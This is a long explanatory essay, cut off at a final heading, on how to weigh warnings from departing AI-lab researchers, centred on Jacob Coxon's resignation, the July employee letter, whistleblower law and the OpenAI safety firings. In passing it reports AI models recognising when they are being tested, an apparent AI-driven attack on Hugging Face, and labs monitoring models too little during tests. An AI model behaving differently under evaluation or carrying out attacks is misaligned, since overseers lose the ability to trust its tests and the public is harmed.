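Dario Amodei went further than his company did. He told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, and the essay he had published the day before shows more clearly what he accepted. According to paddo, the essay opens with two of Coxon's concerns: recursive self-improvement, "including at Anthropic", and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei therefore conceded that the danger is real and that his own company is contributing to one source of it, but not that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly.

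The companies said little in their official responses. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Anthropic later told CBS that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". According to paddo, OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

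Anthropic's sentence and every claim in the thread could all be true, because a company can have the best safeguards in an industry where no company's safeguards are good enough. That is more or less what Hubinger and Pachocki say. Neither company denied that its staff fear extinction, but this doesn't confirm that they do. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and their lawyers would probably have advised saying little whether the thread was true or false.

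Narrower questions would be harder to answer with a slogan. A reporter could ask Anthropic whether it has ever delayed a training run because of a safety result, who decided and how long the delay lasted. According to MPR News, the company had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", so it should be able to give an example.

### The July letter

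The largest body of testimony is the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which was published before Coxon's thread. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a version with 1,324 signatures a few days after the letter was published.

thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the text. The signers say that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They want the tools for pacing to come from an international effort.

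This supports Coxon's claims about the race and the possibility of losing control, but not those about extinction or irresponsibility. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters deliberately kept the wording ambiguous so people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity. Ambiguous wording attracts signatures but makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

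People close to the letter describe the signers' aims differently. Marks, who signed it, says that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that "they don't want a pause". Both could be right, since slowing down is different from pausing. But a legislator's aide who quoted the letter as a demand for either would misrepresent it, because the signers asked for the means to slow down later.

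The signers are also a small part of the workforce. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google's AI staff, or about 4% overall. The other 96% didn't necessarily disagree, since many had probably had no time to read the text and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. But the fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google suggests that opinion varies a good deal between labs, unless the organisers knew more people at Anthropic.

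Signing the letter was also less rebellious than the number of signatures suggests. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who signs alongside their chief executive takes very little risk, so most of the signatures are weaker evidence of how strongly people feel than a resignation is.

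### How far the witnesses are independent

Corroboration is most valuable when it comes from someone who would have noticed if the first person was wrong. The witnesses here overlap heavily. The list that akrolsmir copied includes Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Pachocki, Amodei, Wolfe, Williams, and Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October. An article that cites 1,300 signatures in July and then a wave of insiders in September counts some of the same people twice.

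Lambert makes the sharpest argument against relying on them. He says that people at the labs, Anthropic above all, "operate with a religious energy", and that living in that environment will distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. He considers Coxon sincere and most of the individuals blameless. He also offers a reason for overconfidence. Many of these researchers bet on AI early and have been right repeatedly, which makes it tempting to believe the next forecast as well.

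Lambert's argument is plausible, though his evidence is his own experience and that of friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic, a group with its own culture. The argument counts against the forecast, but not against Coxon's report of what his colleagues believe. If a shared culture pushes everyone towards the same belief, that report is more likely to be true. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, also concludes that lab researchers "truly do believe" there is a reasonable chance of superintelligent AI killing everyone. Hubinger and Marks are close to ideal witnesses on this question because they are describing their own beliefs.

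As evidence that AI really could kill everyone, their agreement counts for less, because colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. Statistics has a standard way to express how much less. Suppose *n* people each estimate something, all with the same typical error, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. The effective number of independent opinions is then

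n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If one person's estimate has variance σ², a measure of how widely it tends to miss, the average of *n* correlated estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula above. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household.

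If five colleagues' opinions have a correlation ρ of 0.6, they count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent opinions. At the same correlation, 1,300 people count as 1,300/(1 + 1,299 × 0.6), or about 1.7, so the additional 1,295 people add only about a fifth of an independent opinion. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.7 here, however many people sign.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between lab employees' errors about extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone could before the outcome is known. The result depends heavily on this value. At a ρ of 0.2, the five colleagues would count for 2.8 opinions and the 1,300 for about 5. The calculation also treats all the signatures as opinions about the same question, which is generous given the letter's wording. Under any reasonable choice of ρ, a large group of colleagues counts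 for far fewer opinions than it has members.

By the same formula, two people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 count for about 1.7 opinions, as much as all 1,300 did at 0.6. An assessor would therefore learn more from one well-informed person with a different background than from another hundred signatures from Anthropic.

Some people already see that kind of diversity in the letter. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the agreement was striking because the industry has so many bitter rivalries. Rivalry does lower the correlation, since a Google employee gains nothing by repeating Anthropic's views, but probably not by much. Staff often move between competing labs, as Coxon did, and everyone who signed in July had just read about the attack on Hugging Face.

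Well-informed outsiders are hard to find for the same reason. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also sees a meaningful risk. His ties to OpenAI make him less independent than his government role suggests. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that he once led alignment work there and had joined its board that same week. Constantin also reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". That official is probably less likely to make the same errors as the labs, but independence is of limited use unless the person has also studied the question.

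This arithmetic doesn't apply to a claim like Kokotajlo's about India. Even 1,300 colleagues who had only heard about it could not have settled that claim, but one engineer who had seen the test logs could have.

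## What a departing researcher may disclose

A researcher who resigns usually can't show a company's test logs to a reporter, because the logs belong to the company and the researcher has almost always signed a confidentiality agreement. A warning may therefore lack documents either because none exist or because the researcher isn't free to share them. An assessor can often tell which is more likely by finding out what the researcher could safely disclose, and to whom.

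### Contracts and trade secrets

Confidentiality agreements cover nearly everything an employee learns at work, and they normally stay in force after the employee leaves. Trade secret law also lets a company sue someone who reveals valuable information it has tried to keep secret, such as a training method. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't protect a researcher who thinks a legal training run could kill people.

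A confidentiality term can keep a departing researcher from supporting a warning with documents. A non-disparagement term can prevent the warning altogether, because it forbids criticism even when the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong term of this kind and to keep its existence secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

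Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement terms and dropped those terms from its standard exit paperwork. Former employees still had a duty of confidentiality.

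Anthropic also put non-disparagement terms in some exit agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in 2024 that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it and to raise safety concerns. So Coxon and Benton could probably criticise Anthropic in 2026 without breaking a contract, but they could not publish its files.

Some limits on disclosure apply long before a researcher resigns. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, some evidence that a departing researcher might have cited was never published.

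### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

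1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let employees raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
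4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. But the signers asked for it only as a last resort, and said employees should not need it once an adequate anonymous process existed.

### What the law protects in late 2026

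American whistleblower law mostly protects private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but much of what frightens AI researchers is legal. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and told a government body in advance that the model was dangerous. It is unclear whether any law would have protected this employee, who could not have pointed to a rule the company was breaking.

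California closed part of this gap on 29 September 2025, when it enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). California law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but it protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only when they come from "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). These incidents include injuries or deaths caused by a loss of control over a model (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*).

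The definition of "covered employee" is vague. Robinson, who oversaw safety reports, would probably have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have. Contractors don't qualify, since an analysis by the California State Assembly lists their removal among the late changes to the bill.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

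To be protected by SB 53, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report must go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists and the public are not on the list, so SB 53 would not have protected Coxon's thread even if he had been a covered employee.

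Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the reporting employee monthly and share summaries with officers and directors quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the report accuses. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employers must give staff written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it. A researcher who leaves a Californian lab should therefore already know about these routes.

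A company can still fail to act on an internal report. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress cite *New York Times* reporting about two OpenAI employees. Months before the Hugging Face attack, the employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

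The European Union's route is open to more people. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive covers contractors and former employees. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The report has to concern a breach, but the Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so a company that ignores a serious danger could be in breach. The directive might not help much if a company fires a researcher in San Francisco.

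Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths or a violation of the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible for it.

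In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another. Researchers who had resigned by then could not rely on the proposed protections.

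### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have to believe that speaking up is safe, and the departure of three safety researchers from OpenAI in autumn 2026 probably made that harder to believe there. The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's statement that an investigation had confirmed violations of its policies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

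The fired researchers say the reasons they were given don't make sense. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes their posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that he heard he had talked too much to outside safety groups, and he called the firings "pretextual". The stated reason for Wang's firing was accessing an executive's email.

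Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Wang had received access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. He had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three also denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology publication.

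OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company calls this a "breach of trust" and says the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including keeping outside safety auditors. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

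The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Balesni's account implies that he shared some material, so part of the dispute may be about what counted as sensitive. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while they were working on it, which seems to conflict with the company's reference to "clear policies". Wang's story is the easiest to check, because her request to IT and her message to the executive should be in OpenAI's records.

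Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, remaining staff have to guess what they may tell an outside safety group until the company answers publicly.

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner. He later said that the alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for feedback. A court may examine a similar dispute at Elon Musk's xAI, where a former engineer has sued in California, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Such cases are hard to win because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal.

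### How much missing documents count against a warning

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether the researcher had a safe way to disclose. Suppose an assessor thinks an accusation about a company is as likely to be true as false. If it is false, the researcher has no genuine documents to produce. If it is true, let *q* be the chance that the researcher would still produce none. Once no documents appear, the probability that the accusation is true becomes

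q / (1 + q)

If a contract forbids disclosure, *q* might be 0.95, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 49%. If the researcher had a safe route that 60% of people in that position would have used, *q* is 0.4, and the researcher's failure to use it lowers the probability from 50% to about 29%. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why missing documents are weak evidence against a warning when the researcher could not lawfully share them, and stronger evidence when the researcher had a safe route and did not use it.

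The safe routes are mostly confidential. Journalists can't see a report to California's Attorney General, and the public learned of the two OpenAI employees' warnings only months later. Critics should therefore not expect to find the evidence on social media. A reporter should ask the researcher whether they made a report, when, and to which office. A researcher who accuses a company of hiding a specific danger but never used an available protected route should be able to explain why. Fear of retaliation is a reasonable explanation, particularly at OpenAI since October.

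The rule applies only to claims that documents could support, so it doesn't cover forecasts of extinction. It also hardly applies to Coxon's accusation against Anthropic, because he said he had seen no lapse there to document.

### What a researcher can say without documents

A departing researcher can usually disclose their job, their dates of employment and the date they raised a concern. They can also name a public commitment and ask whether the company has kept it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did this with Altman's 12 September promise that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anyone can ask the evaluators whether they have that access.

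Disclosing internal decisions is legally riskier, because a contract may prohibit revealing even that a decision was made, so a researcher should consult a lawyer first. But a general description gives competitors very little information. For example, a researcher might say that in the spring the company shortened a test its published policy requires, and that the minutes of its safety committee record the decision. A regulator, a court or a congressional committee would then know which records to demand, and the researcher would not have revealed how the model works.

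## Checking the speaker's knowledge and interests

When a departing researcher describes a decision from memory, without records, the public has to judge whether to believe the account. That depends on what the researcher was in a position to know and what they gain from being believed.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a general version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree about something the layperson doesn't understand, and listed five kinds of evidence:

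1. the arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer the other side
2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman thought that track records might be the layperson's best evidence. People who can't check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. This test is hard to apply to extinction, so an assessor has to use the same person's shorter-term forecasts. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls an engineer who had left OpenAI and was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. That engineer was wrong, though one unnamed person's mistake is little evidence about anyone else. Kokotajlo anticipated much of the progress in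 chatbots in a year-by-year forecast he published in 2021, before he joined OpenAI.

Coxon has no comparable record yet, but he has made a prediction that can be checked. According to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026), he told technically minded students at a Stanford event in November that they had about a year to contribute at the frontier labs before recursive self-improvement takes over. If the labs are still hiring many junior researchers in 2028, and those researchers are doing useful work, Coxon will have been wrong about the pace, and we should have less confidence in his longer-term forecasts.

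Coxon's credentials are good, but they matter less than either side suggests. Lichtenberg points out that more senior and more credentialed people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, so someone who wants an eminent scientist's opinion on extinction can consult Hinton's instead. Expertise in machine learning is also only part of what the forecast requires. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think. He sees less reason to think that people at the labs have broad expertise about how the world works.

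### What each job lets a researcher see

"AI insider" covers people with very different jobs. The table gives a rough idea of what three of them would learn at work.

| Job | Examples | Well placed to know | No special view of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Coxon | How fast new models are improving; how big the next training runs are; what colleagues say over lunch | Most safety test results; what executives decide in private |
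| Head of safety reports | Robinson | Which tests ran before a launch, what they found and what the report left out | Models at an early stage of research; whether anyone could align a superintelligence |
| Alignment lead | Leike, Hubinger | Which methods have failed; how much staff and computing power the work gets; whether a plan exists | How an AI system would overcome armies, governments and public health services |

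People also learn things outside their own jobs, so a reporter should ask whether the researcher saw what each claim describes or heard about it from a colleague.

Coxon gave two reasons for resigning. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a *TIME* interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, quotes him as saying that things are obviously speeding up and that "they're not under control". As a pretraining researcher, he is an excellent source on whether things are speeding up, but Hubinger or Leike would know more about whether they are under control.

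He also told *TIME* that no single breakthrough had made him leave. As far as anyone can tell from his interviews, he saw the same trend that outsiders can follow in published results, only earlier and in more detail. This matters because many readers assume that someone who quits in alarm must have seen something terrible. Axios encouraged that assumption by ending its interview with the line that researchers like Coxon were warning about "what they saw".

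Some of what he reports is first-hand. He told Axios that AI models know when people are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in 2025, described similar behaviour, so readers don't need to rely on him for it. At Stanford, though, he talked about AI-engineered nanotechnology and said that attack is easier than defence in biological warfare. He may be right, but working on pretraining would not have taught him this, and a legislator's aide should ask a biosecurity specialist instead.

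### How long Coxon worked at the labs

Accounts differ on the length of Coxon's career, and some of the shorter figures came from people who wanted to discredit him. Marcus, who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, complains of "lies about how long he worked at Anthropic" and suspects that some of them came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He also calls it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee, since Coxon spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

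Jacob Coxon told Axios the day after he resigned that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of the six that employees must stay before their shares vest. This is the best evidence of how long he worked there. TechSpot reports that he worked at OpenAI from July 2023 until he moved to Anthropic in July 2026, which would make his stay about two months at most. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, found reports ranging from six weeks to four months.

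Four months is the most likely figure, because it comes from Coxon and fits the vesting dates he gave. It would put his move in about May 2026. An employment record could confirm the figure, but the difference has little effect on how to assess the warning, because in every account he spent about three years at the two labs, nearly all of it at OpenAI, and left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares.

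His short stay limits what he can say about Anthropic. A new employee in pretraining could easily miss a lapse in safety testing, so his remark that he had seen none is only weak evidence that there were none. He is better placed to compare the two companies, because he had just come from OpenAI after years there and would notice if his new colleagues had an exaggerated idea of it. He told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China, which can help justify pushing ahead.

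### The charge of hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but presents the promised benefits as dangers. Such criticism helps the company by spreading the belief that its product is immensely powerful. When AI executives do this themselves, Hamiel calls it the "human extinction humble brag". He adds that competition encourages this, because if Altman says that OpenAI's models could end humanity and Amodei stays silent about his own, customers may conclude that OpenAI has the better models.

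Marcus thinks a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the frontier companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each new alarm with billions more. On this view, the timing of Coxon's thread looks suspicious. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a share offering, might list by mid-October, and could be worth nearly $2 trillion. Axios reported that when Hubinger backed Coxon, many people took his post for either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

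According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), sceptics also argue that frightened voters demand rules, the big labs help to write them, and the rules then make it so expensive to experiment with new models that no start-up can compete. Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op" that had been planned long before.

Critics who argue that extinction warnings help sell AI weaken their case when they accuse Coxon of lying, because the argument doesn't depend on it. A company can profit from an employee's sincere terror, and if fear sells AI, sincere fear probably sells more of it than feigned fear.

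Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote in the thread that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Anyone running a marketing stunt would say the same, so his denial adds almost nothing. He told Axios, more persuasively, that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, so he would profit if talk of extinction raised the value of every AI company and lose money if it led to the temporary ban he suggested.

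His warning is also a strange advertisement. Companies about to sell shares do not usually want a researcher to say publicly that they are behaving irresponsibly, or that a government may need to stop them from improving their main product. General talk of extinction might attract investors, but an accusation of recklessness should also make them think about lawsuits and regulators. Hamiel objects that the companies were "doubling down" instead of trying to silence Coxon, but his example is Hubinger, who was giving his own opinion, whereas Anthropic praised its safeguards in its official statement.

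Marcus's claim about investment is harder to judge. Investors did put a lot of money into AI while people were warning about it, but the models were also improving and customers were paying for them. Marcus doesn't compare these explanations. Anthropic's listing doesn't settle the question either. The company went public on 19 November, and Shultz (2026) noted in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that its filing contained "apocalyptic warnings" that AI might end the world. Anthropic therefore passed Azhar's test, but so would a company that used the warnings to sell shares.

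The argument about regulation is stronger than the one about marketing. Coxon's ban would hurt the leading labs first, since they do the most to improve models, but it might also preserve their lead and let them keep selling their existing models. That is a reason to examine who would benefit from a particular bill, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Critics have interests too. Musk owns a frontier lab that competes with both of the companies Coxon accused, and Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI himself. Executives who reassure the public should get the same scrutiny. Leaders at both companies would benefit greatly if safety and capability did not inherently conflict. According to Fortune, they have argued that this is the case, on the grounds that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time.

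### The charge that he serves a campaign

Other critics say almost the opposite, that Coxon was working for people who want to stop AI companies. Ough reports that the researcher Parker Thayer saw the thread as the start of a well-funded operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Thayer found that the accounts of people known for predicting AI doom had amplified the thread in its first minutes. He connected them to two funders, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds the first, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, partly funds the second. Both men have also invested in Anthropic.

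Two other articles extend the accusation beyond Coxon. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reports that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. In *INVESTIGATION*, published in the *Stanford Review*, a student publication, Justin Wang (2026) alleges a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it funds much of the research on AI safety.

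These funders have a conflict of interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that the next wave of such funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. An organisation that expects its budget to come from AI shares has a reason to be lenient with AI companies. But this makes the theory about Coxon less plausible, because a campaign that needed Anthropic's listing to succeed is unlikely to have arranged for one of the company's researchers to call it irresponsible a few weeks beforehand.

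Goertzel makes the most detailed personal case against Coxon. He says that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip", because the records no longer seem to be public. He concludes that Coxon was a long-time believer in AI doom who joined the industry to change it from inside, then chose his moment to speak.

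Even if all this is accurate, it doesn't show that anyone told Coxon what to write. Goertzel thinks that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that he has real technical ability. Both judgments are credible because Goertzel is a critic of Coxon. But he makes one objection that an assessor should take seriously. If Coxon expected catastrophe before he worked at a lab, his fear is weak evidence about what he saw there.

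Coxon fairly clearly planned his launch, since he had arranged the *Wall Street Journal* interview before he posted. Beyond that the evidence is thin. Lambert suspects, but does not know, that Coxon told safety advocates that morning and asked them to amplify the thread. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, a thread on the forum Free Republic, copied a post by the publication Pirate Wires that cited anonymous sources. They said that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted he was not working with any third party. One source added that DEY. had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

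Hiring a publicist is ordinary, and someone with an important message might well want one. Falsely denying it would be worse, because much of Coxon's warning consists of private conversations that only he can describe. His denial may have been true at the time if he hired the firm later, but the story about Soares, if accurate, makes that less likely. Journalists who interviewed Coxon could settle part of this, since they know who contacted them and when.

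His later behaviour doesn't look much like a disciplined campaign. At Stanford he called political activism "kind of cringe". According to Grayson, he also said that people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and people who wrote the forecast *AI 2027* had privately discussed whether a coup led by Anthropic against the US government would benefit the world. That claim is second-hand and nobody has confirmed it, but a publicist for the safety movement would surely have advised him not to mention it.

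### What a sacrifice proves

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when making it requires no sacrifice, it doesn't commit the speaker to anything, and no one can check it. Cheap talk can still inform people when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Otherwise the listener should look for a *costly signal*, an action that requires too great a sacrifice for someone who is only pretending. Michael Spence gave the standard account in 1973, using the example of workers who get an education to show employers that they are able.

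The cost has to fall in the right range. If *C* is the cost of the action, it separates sincere speakers from pretenders when

gain to a pretender < *C* < gain to a sincere speaker

where the sincere speaker's gain includes a clear conscience and any harm they expect to prevent. Suppose that fame is worth $500,000 to an opportunist. If resigning costs $2 million, the opportunist will stay, so whoever resigns probably means it. If it costs $100,000, the opportunist may resign as well, and an observer can't tell them apart.

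Axios did not report what Coxon's shares would have been worth, but the dates suggest that he gave up a lot. The shares would have vested in early November, and Anthropic went public on 19 November. Shultz writes that the company now employs new billionaires and multimillionaires. Coxon's OpenAI equity probably made the loss easier to bear, and he has gained an audience and perhaps a career. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, notes that he had a Wikipedia article by the next day. But he could hardly have expected this when he resigned, because earlier warnings had reached far fewer people.

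Greed does not easily explain the timing of Coxon's resignation. An opportunist could have waited two months, collected the shares and then resigned during the share offering, when financial reporters across the country were writing about Anthropic. Coxon's decision makes more sense if he believed that a two-month delay mattered.

Kokotajlo's sacrifice is even stronger evidence of sincerity, because he made it to stay free to speak. When he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he didn't know the company would later let him keep his equity. Axios contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. They may have been just as sincere, but their resignations are weaker evidence of it.

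Other former employees benefited from leaving. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company ever since its founders quit OpenAI, and those founders now run a business worth more than a trillion dollars. Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, about a month after leaving OpenAI. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, started an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. All of them might believe the world is safer with responsible people in charge of the technology or the money. But an ambitious person without that belief might have done the same things, so their choices are weak evidence that they are worried.

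The same test works on companies. Coxon said at Stanford that the labs give only "lip service" to slowing down, to prevent a mass exodus of employees. An executive can call for caution without losing money, but a company that delays a profitable model loses revenue. OpenAI cancelled its latest model over safety problems, which is better evidence of caution than essays could be, so Coxon's claim that the labs offer only lip service looks too strong.

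A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Many people have given up everything they owned because they expected the world to end on a particular date.

Motives matter most when we depend on a person's word. Coxon reports that executives express more fear in private than in the press, and a listener who wasn't in the room has to trust him, so his honesty and interests are relevant. Biologists, however, can examine his claim that attack is easier than defence in biological warfare without knowing who pays him, and his motives don't affect whether it is true. A speaker with a stake in the conclusion might still leave out contrary evidence, so a suspicious motive is a good reason to look for what is missing from an argument, but it doesn't refute the argument.

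### Who resigns, and how much a resignation tells us

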